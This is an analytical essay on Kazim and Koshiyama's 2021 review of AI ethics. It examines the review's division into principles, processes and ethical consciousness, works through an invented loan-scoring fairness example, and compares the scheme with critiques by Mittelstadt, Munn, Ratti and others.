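# Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama's "A high-level overview of AI ethics" (2021)

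## The paper, its authors and the debate it entered

*A high-level overview of AI ethics*, by Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama, is a review article about the moral questions that artificial intelligence (AI) raises and how people have tried to answer them. It appeared in September 2021 in *Patterns*, an Elsevier journal, as article 100314 of volume 2, issue 9. The authors had posted a preprint on the online repository SSRN in 2020. Both worked at University College London at the time, Kazim as a philosopher among computer scientists and Koshiyama as a computer science student in the last year of his doctorate. They distinguish three approaches to AI ethics: stating principles, designing processes, and encouraging ethical consciousness in the people who build the systems.

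*A High-Level Overview of AI Ethics* is a conceptual review. According to the summary on the website of Holistic AI, Kazim and Koshiyama's company, its aim is "a high-level conceptual discussion of the field" that introduces basic concepts and sketches the approaches and main themes. Kazim and Koshiyama ran no experiment and did not search the literature systematically. Hermann (2021), by contrast, in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*, searched three databases by keyword, followed up references, and picked out 300 possibly relevant articles before reviewing them in detail. Another researcher could repeat that search and see what it missed, but a conceptual review allows no such check, so readers have to judge it by whether its distinctions are clear and help with actual systems.

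### AI ethics and digital ethics

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* defines AI as the use of machines for tasks that normally take human intelligence. AI ethics is the study of the moral questions raised by building and using such machines, and the effort to act on the answers. Kazim and Koshiyama describe it as a young field that grew out of concern about AI's impact. They place it within digital ethics, the wider field that deals with new digital technologies.

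Kazim kept this placement in a later article with the philosopher Robert Hanna, *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics* (2021). They cite the preprint of the review and name three of the technologies that digital ethics covers: AI, big data analytics (the search for patterns in very large datasets) and blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). A blockchain that makes personal records impossible to delete raises a privacy question for digital ethics even without AI, while a program that ranks job applicants raises questions for both digital ethics and AI ethics.

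Hanna and Kazim also try to define digital ethics and AI ethics precisely. They take ethics to be the domain of people's basic commitments, ideals and values. Morality is the core of ethics, the attempt to guide conduct by formulating and following principles that reflect those commitments. Digital ethics is then the attempt to guide how people design and use digital technology, and AI ethics is the same attempt for computers in particular. Both concern only human conduct, because Hanna and Kazim see computers as tools that people make for their own purposes and for which people alone are responsible.

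Hanna and Kazim's definition of AI is less successful. They define "digital technology" and "artificial intelligence" in the same way, as a machine, or part of one, that processes information for some purpose by the rules of Turing computation, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step calculation. By this definition, a pocket calculator would count as AI. But if everything digital is also AI, the two fields cover the same objects, and it is hard to see how one could be part of the other. The encyclopedia's definition allows AI to be a subset of digital technology, though it is also imprecise, since arithmetic required human intelligence too until machines did it.

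Other writers treat AI ethics more as a toolkit. *All that glitters is not gold*, a review of AI principles, adopts a definition of AI ethics as a set of values, principles and techniques for guiding the development and use of AI by widely accepted standards of right and wrong. In a later interview with Behrens, *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI*, Kazim defined it much more broadly, as the social, political and psychological impacts of automation on society. His definition includes many problems that no engineer could fix by changing a system, such as the loss of jobs.

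Scholars disagreed in 2021, and still disagree, about whether AI ethics is a subject to study or a set of standards to apply. Hanna and Kazim called the field a "big tent" that covered legal compliance, futurist speculation and even moral panic, with no common set of basic concepts. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) still found that sudden and chaotic growth had kept the field from becoming a discipline with its own questions and methods. An introductory overview of the field was clearly useful in 2021, but it was also likely to become outdated.

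### The authors

Kazim took a master's degree in chemistry and then a doctorate in philosophy, according to *Emre Kazim*, a speaker biography from Global Data Innovation. After the doctorate he wrote an article on how technologies such as AI and blockchain were disrupting the structures of the state. He argued there, as he told Leavy in *The Rise of Algorithmic Auditing*, that people needed to re-examine the social contract, the idea that political authority rests on an agreement among the governed. The article led him to others working on what they then called digital ethics. He told Behrens that he ended up in UCL's computer science department "by accident" in 2018. There he followed regulation and policy and thought about consent and explainability, or whether anyone can find out why a system gave a particular result.

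Koshiyama's training was quantitative. The Org, a site with company and staff profiles, lists a first degree in economics and a master's in electrical engineering, both from universities in Rio de Janeiro, and a UCL doctorate in computational finance and machine learning from 2016 to 2020. Kazim says Koshiyama was interested in how to assess an algorithm technically and test its robustness. Koshiyama had also written a 2019 article on algorithms, law and regulation with Philip Treleaven and Jeremy Barnett, which Hanna and Kazim cite.

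The two met at UCL in 2018, according to International Curators Forum's *Emre Kazim*, a short profile. They later founded Holistic AI, which audits AI systems and sells software for managing their risks. The British company register, in Companies House's *Company Overview for HOLISTIC AI LIMITED (12962678)*, gives the date of incorporation as 20 October 2020, which is consistent with Kazim's remark to Leavy that the company came at least two years after his move into digital ethics. AI Magazine's *TOP 10* (2026), a list of ethical AI platforms, names the founders as co-chief executives and gives the company's headquarters as California.

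### Public scandals and the wave of guidelines

Hermann traces the discussion of AI's moral implications to 1960 papers by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel and the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The public joined the discussion in the later 2010s. Kazim told Behrens that when he arrived in the department in 2018, people had begun to ask what algorithms were doing and whether algorithms were manipulating them.

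He named three cases. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Courts in the United States were using algorithms to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Amazon had abandoned a CV-screening program because it was biased against women. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, add two more. Google's photo software labelled a Black couple as gorillas in 2015, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, spread racist and sexist messages on Twitter.

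These are different sorts of failure. The core of the Cambridge Analytica affair was the taking of personal data, which would have been wrong whatever software the firm then ran on it, so it belongs to digital ethics at least as much as to AI ethics. The Amazon program went wrong in its outputs. Yet Kazim and Koshiyama put Cambridge Analytica first when they explain the public mood. In *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI as the algorithm auditing industry grows*, a post for the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Koshiyama, Treleaven and Kazim (2021) say that voter manipulation scandals took the problem to the highest levels of public debate.

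Companies, governments and charities responded with documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, searched for every set of ethical principles or guidelines for AI that they could find and arrived at 84, of which 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had one of its own. The researchers then coded the wording of each document and grouped the codes into eleven principles. Five of the eleven turned up in more than half of the documents:

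| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms that counted towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

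No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Beneficence, the duty to do good, appeared in 41, dignity in 13, and solidarity, the least common, in 6. Two years later, Hanna and Kazim built their whole theory on dignity and complained that the documents that appealed to it never adequately explained it.

The totals measure only a common vocabulary. The 68 documents counted for justice and fairness included calls for unbiased data and calls for a right of redress, though a company could satisfy one and ignore the other. Jobin and colleagues noted that the documents diverged on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they concerned and how to carry them out. On transparency, the most common principle, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose how they used data, what a system's limitations were or who was responsible for it. Proposals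 for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while the private sector mostly suggested technical solutions.

The 2019 count is now out of date. In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reviewed 200 guidelines. Their review appeared in *Patterns*, which had published Kazim and Koshiyama's article two years earlier.

Such principles quickly drew criticism. *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* summarises the argument of the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who called them "essentially weak" because no law enforces them and nobody can use them to hold a company to account. Others spoke of "ethics-washing", the use of vague moral language to cover up wrongdoing. Jobin and colleagues had already reported a suspicion that companies were promoting voluntary rules to avoid binding ones.

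A separate complaint applied even to companies that meant well. Hermann, drawing on the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, says the principles lacked mid-level norms and, below those, concrete requirements that fit the legal, technical and social circumstances. In hiring, for example, a mid-level norm for fairness might be that a screening tool should not reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men. A requirement would then specify the test, the largest difference the company will tolerate, and the person who must act when the tool exceeds it. Most of the guidelines named fairness but gave neither norms nor requirements. The distance between a general principle and what an engineer or manager must do to meet it is called the principles-to-practice gap.

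The principles still had some use. A 2020 report for the Council of Europe, by two of the three researchers behind the 2019 count, used the five most common ones as a guide to where authorities should consider binding oversight, and advised policymakers to clear up the ambiguities first. Regulators were also starting to act. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had consulted on draft guidance for auditing AI, and the European Commission proposed a regulation on AI in April 2021. By the time the review appeared in its journal that September, the debate had largely shifted from which values to endorse to how to check that a system met them.

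### Preprint, company and journal version

Kazim and Koshiyama were already working on that question of checking. Kazim, Denny and Koshiyama (2021), in *AI auditing and impact assessment*, examined the Information Commissioner's draft guidance section by section and recommended changes. Both men were also among the twenty authors of a much broader survey, Leutner, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Algorithm Auditing*. The dates run as follows:

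- 2020: Kazim and Koshiyama post the preprint of the review on SSRN.
- 20 October 2020: Holistic AI Limited joins the British company register.
- 15 November 2020: the journal *AI and Ethics* receives the paper on the Information Commissioner's guidance, which it puts online on 7 February 2021.
- 2021: the twenty authors post "Towards Algorithm Auditing" on SSRN.
- 10 August 2021: the OECD site runs the post on the auditing industry.
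- September 2021: *Patterns* publishes the review.

The auditing work and the company therefore both began at least ten months before the review reached the journal. By the time it was published, Kazim and Koshiyama had a commercial interest in how organisations put AI ethics into practice.

Kazim told Behrens that Koshiyama and his co-authors first developed the framework in "Towards Algorithm Auditing", that the team then piloted it, and that they spun out the company once they had seen it work. But the company was already on the register in October 2020, and the paper is dated 2021. Most likely, the framework existed in draft well before its authors posted it. In the 2024 journal version, Koshiyama and Treleaven acknowledge a Cisco research grant whose number begins with 2019, which hints at an earlier start but is weak evidence of when the work began. The founders may also have registered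 the company early and begun trading later.

The review was the most general piece Kazim published in 2021. Kazim's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists seven articles and a correction for that year. Three of the articles have auditing or impact assessment in their titles, and the others range from the UK's national AI strategy to farming in Africa.

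## Principles, processes and ethical consciousness

Holistic AI's undated post *AI Ethics 101* repeats the opening of the review's abstract almost word for word and divides each of the review's three approaches into parts. It also lists six themes of the field: human agency and oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. The last five correspond closely to the principles that Jobin and colleagues found most often in the 84 guidelines they reviewed.

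### The three approaches

Under the principles approach, governments, companies or professional bodies write guidelines to direct how others develop and use AI. They may never meet the engineers who have to follow them. "A high-level overview of AI ethics" counts three things as principles: abstract statements of values, legal standards, and ideas taken from medical ethics. Legal standards fit awkwardly in this group because the complaint that nobody can enforce principles doesn't apply to them. A bank can drop its own fairness charter whenever it likes, but it must obey a statute against racial discrimination.

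The medical model goes back to *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. They proposed four principles: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. According to *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024), people who use this model apply principles to cases through specification and balancing. Specification means spelling out how a principle bears on the case. Balancing means deciding which principle should prevail when two conflict.

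Critics in the early 1990s thought the four principles gave too little guidance on how to balance them. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* recounts the objection of Clouser and Gert, who called the principles "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters". They argued that without a theory connecting the principles, a doctor facing a conflict between autonomy and avoiding harm could identify both considerations but had no guide to action. The same objection applies to most lists of AI principles, which rarely rank their entries.

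The processes approach deals with harm that comes from bad design or poor management. Holistic AI divides it into ethics by design and governance. Ethics by design means committing to build systems ethically from the start, by consulting experts and adopting clear principles, laws and standards for judging the design. Governance has a technical side, such as recording design choices, and a non-technical side, such as training staff and deciding how much control people keep over the system. Engineers and managers carry out this work and produce test results, records, job descriptions and sign-offs.

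The amount of human control shows how detailed such decisions can become. Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, distinguish three arrangements. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A human on the loop can intervene during design or monitor the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and decides when and how to intervene. A manager has to choose one of these arrangements before anyone can say who was responsible for a particular result.

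Holistic AI describes ethical consciousness as action that comes from moral awareness or a desire to do the right thing. The term does not refer to machine consciousness. Kazim and Koshiyama (2020) use the word "consciousness" in the same way in *The interrelation between data and AI ethics*, where they write of a "growing consciousness" among developers and the public that something needs to be done. The idea resembles virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who acts. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of ethical principles in computing, lists the review's preprint under virtue, but also under duty-based ethics and utilitarianism.

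This is the least tidy of the three categories. Holistic AI includes codes of conduct, compliance, reputation, social responsibility and company culture in it. A code of conduct is a set of principles, and compliance is largely a process. Reputation raises a different problem, because a company that fixes a biased product to avoid bad headlines is not acting from a desire to do the right thing. Kant made this point with a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business. Concern for reputation also gives a company no reason to fix a fault that outsiders will never discover.

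### An invented example: scoring loans

In an invented example, a bank uses a program to score loan applications and approves everyone above a cut-off. The bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups, A and B. If it lent to everyone, 800 people in group A and 600 in group B would repay. The program predicts repayment perfectly, so the bank approves exactly those 1,400 people.

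The bank's first principle is fairness. Kazim and colleagues describe several ways to measure fairness in hiring, and two of them carry over easily to lending. Statistical parity compares the share of each group that the system selects. Equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates, which here means the share of good payers in each group who get a loan. The two measures give opposite verdicts on the perfect program:

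| Measure | Group A | Group B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved | 80% | 60% | Unequal |
| Share of good payers approved | 100% | 100% | Equal |

Equalising approvals at 80% would require the bank to lend to 200 people in group B who will not repay, which could harm them as well as the bank. Equalising at 60% would require it to refuse 200 people in group A who would have repaid. Someone may still favour one of these policies, for example because past discrimination explains why fewer people in group B can afford to repay. But the bank would need more than the word "fairness" in its charter to choose a policy.

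The bank then sets up a process. Its engineers remove ethnicity from the data, but this may achieve little, because other details can carry the same information. Kazim and colleagues give the example of Amazon's hiring tool, which marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". In the loan data, postcodes could indicate ethnicity. So the engineers also test the results, and managers set a limit of five percentage points on the gap between the groups. The perfect program breaks this limit if the gap is measured across all applicants, but meets it if the gap is measured only among good payers. The managers could complete every step of the process without noticing that they had never chosen between these two measures.

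Measurement is also difficult because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Kazim and colleagues suggest comparing a system's decisions with those of another model or with manual screening. But if the human screeners are biased, the check will be biased too.

Finally, suppose the bank employs an officer to review refusals, and she has ninety seconds for each file. She upholds nearly all the refusals. No one has broken a rule and the records are complete, but a colleague who cares about the applicants could see that the review is a sham and complain. Ethical consciousness can help employees notice a failure that the procedure misses. The managers may still ignore the complaint, and even conscientious employees could disagree about which measure of fairness is right.

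### Rivals or stages

The bank can adopt all three approaches at once. In other work, though, Kazim and Koshiyama treat some of them as periods in the history of the field. They wrote in 2020 that AI ethics had passed through a phase of principles and a phase of ethics by design, and had entered a phase of standards and practical operation. The article on recruitment, which appeared in the same month as the journal version of the review, gives a similar sequence of principles, processes, and then assurance and audit. Neither sequence includes ethical consciousness. One likely reason is that an outsider can inspect a company's records and test its software but cannot easily inspect its motives.

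The sequence roughly describes where attention went. It is misleading if it suggests that anyone had finished with principles, because the bank has to return to them when it chooses a measure of fairness. Kazim and Koshiyama also overstate how new the third phase is. They fault the earlier approaches for not seeing that governance has to cover both technical and non-technical matters, yet their own description of the processes phase includes governance, social impact, legal compliance and engineering standards.

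An outsider can check whether staff followed a process and kept the records without appealing to any moral principle, but whether the process is a good one is a moral question. Even procedures that some people consider fair in themselves, such as a lottery or a hearing at which both sides speak, depend on principles. Anyone who prefers a lottery to a sale, for example, does so because of a belief about equal treatment. Holistic AI concedes this by including clear principles in its definition of ethics by design.

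### From principles to practice

Kazim and Koshiyama describe the move from principles to practice as a translation. People first state their values (abstract ethics), then turn them into design requirements and legal norms (applied ethics). Their example is the European Commission's guidance on trustworthy AI. The first two columns below follow their summary, and the third applies it to the invented bank.

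| Value | Practical requirements | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for human dignity | Human agency and oversight | Does the reviewing officer have time to overturn a refusal? |
| Prevention of harm | Safe and reliable technology; care with personal data; benefit to society and the environment | Will the scores still be accurate in a recession? |
| Explicability | Transparency | Can staff tell a refused applicant the reason? |
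| Fairness | Diversity and equal treatment; benefit to society and the environment; accountability | Which gap between groups is too large? |

The terms in the second column are still very general. "Transparency" is hardly more specific than "explicability", and an engineer could not test for either. Most of the work of turning principles into practice is in getting from the second column to the third, which requires knowledge of lending, the law and the bank's software.

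Requirements can also conflict. Kazim and Koshiyama note that writers on AI ethics usually respond by calling for trade-offs that depend on context. In criminal sentencing, it may be right to give up some privacy so that a defendant can learn how a system calculated the sentence. With social media data, it may be right to protect privacy even if nobody can then explain how the system used a particular person's data. Kazim and Koshiyama see a difficulty in this, because privacy should not depend on context if it is fundamental. Human rights law treats dignity as something that no one may trade away, and European data protection law calls the protection of personal data a fundamental right.

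Kazim and Koshiyama also argue that conflicts over privacy differ in kind from conflicts over fairness. In their view, full privacy is an ideal that people fall short of only for practical reasons. Fairness has no such ideal because its versions compete with each other. For example, a step towards equality between men and women may increase inequality between racial groups. The loan figures support the claim about fairness, since even a perfect program could not satisfy both measures. The claim about privacy is weaker. A borrower with a good record wants the bank to see it, so complete privacy would not be the best outcome even if it were practical.

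Others had tried to close the gap with tools. In *From What to How* (2020), Jessica Morley and colleagues sorted the available methods by the principle each served and the stage of development at which engineers could use it. They found that the methods were concentrated on explaining the results of systems already built. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) likewise reports a mismatch between the tools on offer and those that designers and developers find useful. A catalogue of tools would help the bank measure the gap between its two groups, but would not help it decide which gap matters.

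Scholars also disagree about what is missing. According to *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, some blame a lack of practical methods, others a lack of regulation, and Morley and colleagues a lack of translation. The invented bank lacks all three. Its engineers need a test, its managers need a reason to act on a bad result, and both need someone to explain what fairness requires.

The field needs several disciplines because of that last task. Holistic AI names philosophy, computer science and law as its sources. The list leaves out social science, from which the bank could learn why fewer people in group B repay and how a refusal affects a family. *Ethics as attention to context* recommends that AI ethicists work with social scientists as well as software engineers, and draw on virtue ethics and the ethics of care, which starts from people's relationships and needs.

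### Are principles enough, or any use?

Brent Mittelstadt's best-known objection to the principles approach is that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. He compares AI with medicine, where a similar set of principles has had real influence. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* lists four things that medicine has and AI development lacks, at least to the same degree:

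- common goals
- a long professional history with clear descriptions of a practitioner's duties
- methods for turning principles into practice
- professional accountability

This objection applies directly to the review's scheme. Holistic AI recommends medical ethics as a model because it is robust and has accountability measures, but those strengths come from the medical profession's institutions. A doctor who ignores a patient's refusal of treatment can lose the right to practise. A data scientist at the bank needs no licence, and the bank's interest in profit may conflict with the applicant's interest in getting a loan. Adopting the four principles would not create a body like a medical board to enforce them.

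Kazim and Koshiyama can answer part of Mittelstadt's objection, which is about principles alone, because they also consider processes and ethical consciousness. Processes can supply some of the missing methods, and governance can make particular people at a company accountable to their managers. But neither can give a lender and a borrower the same goals, and a single company cannot create a profession. Ethical consciousness might eventually support a profession, but only if an outside body could set duties and discipline people who broke them.

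Luke Munn went further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022). He called AI principles meaningless, because people dispute what they require; isolated, because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because nothing happens to those who break them. He also thought they were a dangerous distraction that drew money and effort away from better work. His claim that principles are toothless does not hold for the legal standards that Holistic AI counts as principles. His claim that they are meaningless is strong against a charter that lists only "fairness", but it does not show that principles are useless, since the bank's managers need some idea of fairness to see that their choice of measure matters. Munn's alternatives include more attention to accuracy and auditing, but auditors also need a standard to judge a system against.

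The dispute has since moved towards procedure. In 2025 Ball and Helliwell, two philosophers at Northeastern University London, proposed a "3D model" that gives developers ethical questions to answer during design, development and deployment. This is a processes approach in the review's terms. Ratti describes two criticisms of AI ethics. The older one is that it gives practitioners too little guidance. The other is that practitioners who get guidance use off-the-shelf tools and stop thinking about the moral questions. *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* reports a similar worry about reducing principles to checklists. More processes could make this second problem worse. Ethical consciousness, the part of the scheme that Kazim and Koshiyama's phases leave out, is the most direct response to it.

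### Human dignity as a foundation

The three approaches describe ways of acting on moral values without showing that the values are correct. Hanna and Kazim tried to justify such values in February 2021, between the review's preprint and journal version. Their theory draws broadly on Kant, who held that a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has dignity and no equivalent. They derive from this a duty never to treat anyone merely as a means or as a thing.

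Hanna and Kazim begin by asking anyone who doubts that dignity exists whether they would rationally consent to being beheaded merely because of their skin colour, sex or beliefs. The sceptic will answer no, and Hanna and Kazim argue that any sufficient reason for this answer appeals to the sceptic's own dignity. But the sceptic could easily reply that they want to go on living. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that the sceptic believes in their own dignity, and it would need a further step to establish everyone else's.

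Next, Kazim and Koshiyama try to show mathematically that dignity is higher than any price. They say all economic values can be expressed as rational numbers, so in principle someone could write them in an endless list. They then apply Georg Cantor's diagonal method, which builds a new number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. They conclude that some value is categorically above everything on the list. But the number Cantor's method produces is only missing from the list and need not be larger than the entries. Applied to the fractions between 0 and 1, for example, the method gives another number between 0 and 1.

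Hanna and Kazim's second mathematical claim also fails. They treat each person's dignity as infinite and say that two people have twice the dignity of one, and that saving two lives is therefore twice as good. But they rely on the arithmetic of infinite cardinal numbers, in which twice an infinite number is the same infinite number, so saving two people would be no better than saving one. They could give up the mathematics and keep Kant's distinction between dignity and price, which does not depend on it.

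Hanna and Kazim's theory sets a limit on trade-offs that the three approaches lack, because no amount of profit could justify treating an applicant as a mere thing. It also ranks its principles, which would answer Clouser and Gert's complaint if the ranking were detailed enough. At the invented bank, the theory would forbid refusing people merely because they belong to group B. It would not settle which of the two measures of fairness to use, since supporters of each could say that theirs respects the applicants' dignity. Hanna and Kazim hold that people can apply the theory only by designing and sustaining institutions that respect dignity, so the bank would still depend on its managers and on what its review officer can do in ninety seconds.

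## How the review has been cited and how it compares

On 1 February 2024, the bibliographic index exaly listed 49 citations for the journal version of the review and 12 for the preprint. The totals are probably higher now, almost three years later. The review and an article on AI in education were tied as the most cited of Kazim's 22 papers in the index, followed by the SSRN version of "Towards Algorithm Auditing" with 40 citations.

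The two versions of the review had 61 of Kazim's 311 citations, about a fifth. Some works may have cited both versions, so between 49 and 61 separate works cited the review. Kazim's six papers with "audit", "auditing" or "assurance" in their titles together had 119 citations, about twice as many as the review.

Citation counts differ between databases because each covers a different set of journals, books and preprints, and only some merge the versions of a paper. Rankless, another index, lists 42 papers and 339 citations for Kazim, undated. That is nearly twice as many papers as exaly lists, but only 9% more citations. Exaly's own figures are also inconsistent. It lists Kazim's h-index, the largest number n for which he has n papers with at least n citations each, as 8. But the ten most cited papers on its list have at least 11 citations each, which makes his h-index 10. The 49 citations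 are therefore best treated as approximate.

### What citing authors used it for

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an audit of its AI against ethical principles. They expect such audits to help because regular and transparent procedures improve governance, and because people who think ahead when they design a system can spot risks and prevent harm. For the second reason they cite "Kazim & Koshiyama, 2020", which could be either of two works in their reference list, the preprint of the review or a paper on AI assurance. It is probably the review, since they seem to cite the assurance paper separately as an example of an auditing procedure.

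The idea Mökander and Floridi take from the review belongs to its processes approach and fills one sentence of their introduction. AstraZeneca's programme could have illustrated the review's whole scheme. The company published ethical principles in November 2020 and restated them somewhat more concretely in a compliance document. It wrote a playbook for developers, set up a board to review high-risk uses, and started an internal consultancy that also taught staff about the risks of AI. The teaching comes closest to what the review calls ethical consciousness. But the main difficulties they report, such as agreeing on common standards across a decentralised company, all fall under governance, and the review's categories are too broad to separate them.

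Three other documents used the review differently. The survey "Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems" cited the preprint while sorting the literature by ethical theory. Hanna and Kazim cited it when they placed AI ethics within digital ethics. Holistic AI's glossary entry *AI ethics* (2021) cites the review as the source of its definition, which is close to the one Kazim gave Behrens. None of these four citations concerns the review's division into principles, processes and ethical consciousness. Two come from Kazim or his company, and four are too few to show how other citing authors used the review.

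None of the four citations disputes the review either. Munn attacks AI ethics principles in general and is not replying to Kazim and Koshiyama. Ratti divides up the same field without citing the review. *What do academics say about artificial intelligence ethics?*, a study of 221 journal articles, cites two other papers by Kazim but not this one.

### Was there a field to map?

The study of 221 articles examined whether academic AI ethics was a coherent field, with shared concepts, philosophical foundations and citations. The search was done in May 2022, eight months after the review appeared in *Patterns*, and covered peer-reviewed articles in medicine, law, science and engineering, and business and marketing. The study counted how often chosen terms occurred in each article and looked at the five words before and after a term to see what authors meant by it. It also traced which authors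 the articles cited.

*What do academics say about artificial intelligence ethics?* concludes that it may be too early to speak of a coherent field. The articles it reviewed agreed on some problems and solutions, but the same concept often had different meanings in different disciplines. Few mentioned any major philosophical tradition, and few cited the same works. Most of the research had developed in isolation from similar research elsewhere.

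The articles were more alike in what they left out. Labour exploitation, poverty, global inequality and gender inequality were not prominent in any of the disciplines. When the word "exploitation" appeared, it usually referred to the exploitation of data, not workers.

Counting words is a crude method. The category for poverty contained only "poverty" and "economic inequality", so an article about the low pay of people who label training data could go uncounted. The category for capitalism included "private sector", so an article that praised private companies would count as a discussion of capitalism. The sample also had no separate group for philosophy, which may partly explain why philosophical traditions were rare. The lack of shared citations is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the choice of words.

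Kazim and Koshiyama's division can still hold despite much of this evidence, because it sorts the things people do about moral problems. A doctor and an engineer can both write guidelines even if they mean different things by "fairness". The evidence is a bigger problem for their list of themes, since a heading such as "transparency" may group articles on unrelated subjects. It also weakens their claim elsewhere that the field moved from principles to processes and then to audit. Researchers who rarely read each other are unlikely to have gone through the same phases together. In medicine, some may have begun with procedures, since hospitals already had ethics committees.

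### Ratti's three kinds of AI ethics

Ratti begins with the features of an AI system. Its functional features are its task, such as predicting who will repay a loan, and the goal that the task serves, such as deciding who gets one. Its structural features are the training data, the method by which the system learns, the resulting model, and the standards that developers follow in putting these together. He then distinguishes:

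- **Ethics and AI**, which compares a system's tasks and goals with moral or political commitments that people already have.
- **Ethics in AI**, which studies how to build a system so that its structure reflects such commitments.
- **Ethics of AI**, which studies how AI systems and shared practices, such as medicine or higher education, change each other.

Each kind requires different expertise. A lawyer or philosopher can work on ethics and AI with a basic knowledge of the technology. People who work on ethics in AI need to know the technology well and understand how companies work, because they must persuade colleagues to accept limits that may reduce profits. Ratti says Google fired influential ethicists such as Timnit Gebru. Ethics of AI draws on applied ethics, the philosophy of technology and social science. Ratti thinks no single ethicist can cover all of this.

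Ratti distinguishes ethics and AI, which largely matches the principles approach, from ethics in AI, which overlaps with processes. He uses the distinction to defend principles against Munn, who in his view faults work on ethics and AI for failing to do the job of ethics in AI. He compares principles to a constitution, which gives general direction and leaves communities to work out specific standards. People have to weigh principles against each other, whereas a rule settles a case.

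This explains why general principles can still be useful. It doesn't show that anyone has worked out the standards, and the line between the two jobs is hard to draw. Ratti's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, judged it by calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. The news organisation ProPublica judged it by predictive equality, which requires equal rates of false alarms. The program passed the first test and failed the second. Ratti treats the choice of measure as a question for ethics in AI, but later suggests that arguments about such choices belong to ethics and AI. The managers of the invented bank in the loan example would face the same uncertainty about whom to ask.

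Ethics of AI has no counterpart in Kazim and Koshiyama's division. Ratti illustrates it with a widely used program that estimated patients' health risks, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. The program used healthcare spending as a stand-in for illness, but people without insurance or a nearby clinic may spend little however ill they are. It therefore rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Because it appeared to be well calibrated across races, an auditor who checked only calibration would have passed it. To foresee the mistake, developers needed to know how patients got access to care as well as how the program worked. A good process could include that enquiry, but none of the review's three headings would prompt anyone to make it.

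Ratti's scheme has no clear place for ethical consciousness. The closest match in his article is "embedded ethics", a teaching approach launched by Harvard University. Students consider moral problems in their technical courses, while they learn to write algorithms, which is meant to get them used to anticipating such problems. Ratti leaves it out of his scheme because he sees it as a way of teaching AI ethics and because researchers have written little about it so far. Kazim and Koshiyama's division has an advantage here, since the motives of the people who build a system affect what they do with any principle or tool.

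### Everyday life and power

Groen, Sharon and Becker (2026), in *An overview of AI ethics*, sort the literature by how authors describe moral concerns. Those who take a principles approach treat the concerns as universal and fixed, and often decide on them in advance. Those who study "lived realities" look at how people deal with AI in particular places and everyday life. Those who study "power structures" look at the cultural, social, political and economic conditions in which AI is developed. Groen and colleagues regard the three as lenses with different methods and weaknesses, so researchers can apply all of them to the same system. Downes (2026), in a short comment on his website, called the survey "useful though not revolutionary" and pointed out that others had made such divisions before.

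Groen and colleagues complain that most overviews of the field describe moral concerns only in terms of principles. This is partly true of Kazim and Koshiyama's review. Two of its three approaches are not lists of principles, but both usually start from values that someone has already chosen. Neither requires anyone to ask loan applicants what they think is wrong with the program.

The table illustrates the differences by showing where a question about the invented bank's loan program would fit best in each scheme.

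| Question | Kazim and Koshiyama | Ratti | Groen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it fair to refuse people because of a score? | Principles | Ethics and AI | Principles |
| How can engineers reduce the gap between groups? | Processes | Ethics in AI | No clear place |
| Will staff object to a sham review? | Ethical consciousness | No clear place | Lived realities, in part |
| How does a refusal affect a family? | No clear place | Ethics of AI | Lived realities |
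| Who gains from the program, and who could stop it? | No clear place | Ethics and AI, in part | Power structures |

Of the three schemes, Kazim and Koshiyama's is the most useful to a manager deciding what to do next, but it is much less useful to an applicant. In all three of their approaches, the people who act are mainly those who build, manage or regulate AI, while the people it affects have things done for them or to them.

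Kazim and Koshiyama's definition of the field includes AI's political impact, but none of their three headings is about power. Suppose a bank is the only lender in town. Even if its lending program met every test of fairness, its records were complete and its staff meant well, a refused applicant would have nowhere else to go, and the bank could change its terms whenever it liked. To see the problem, someone would have to look at the local market and competition law, not just the program.

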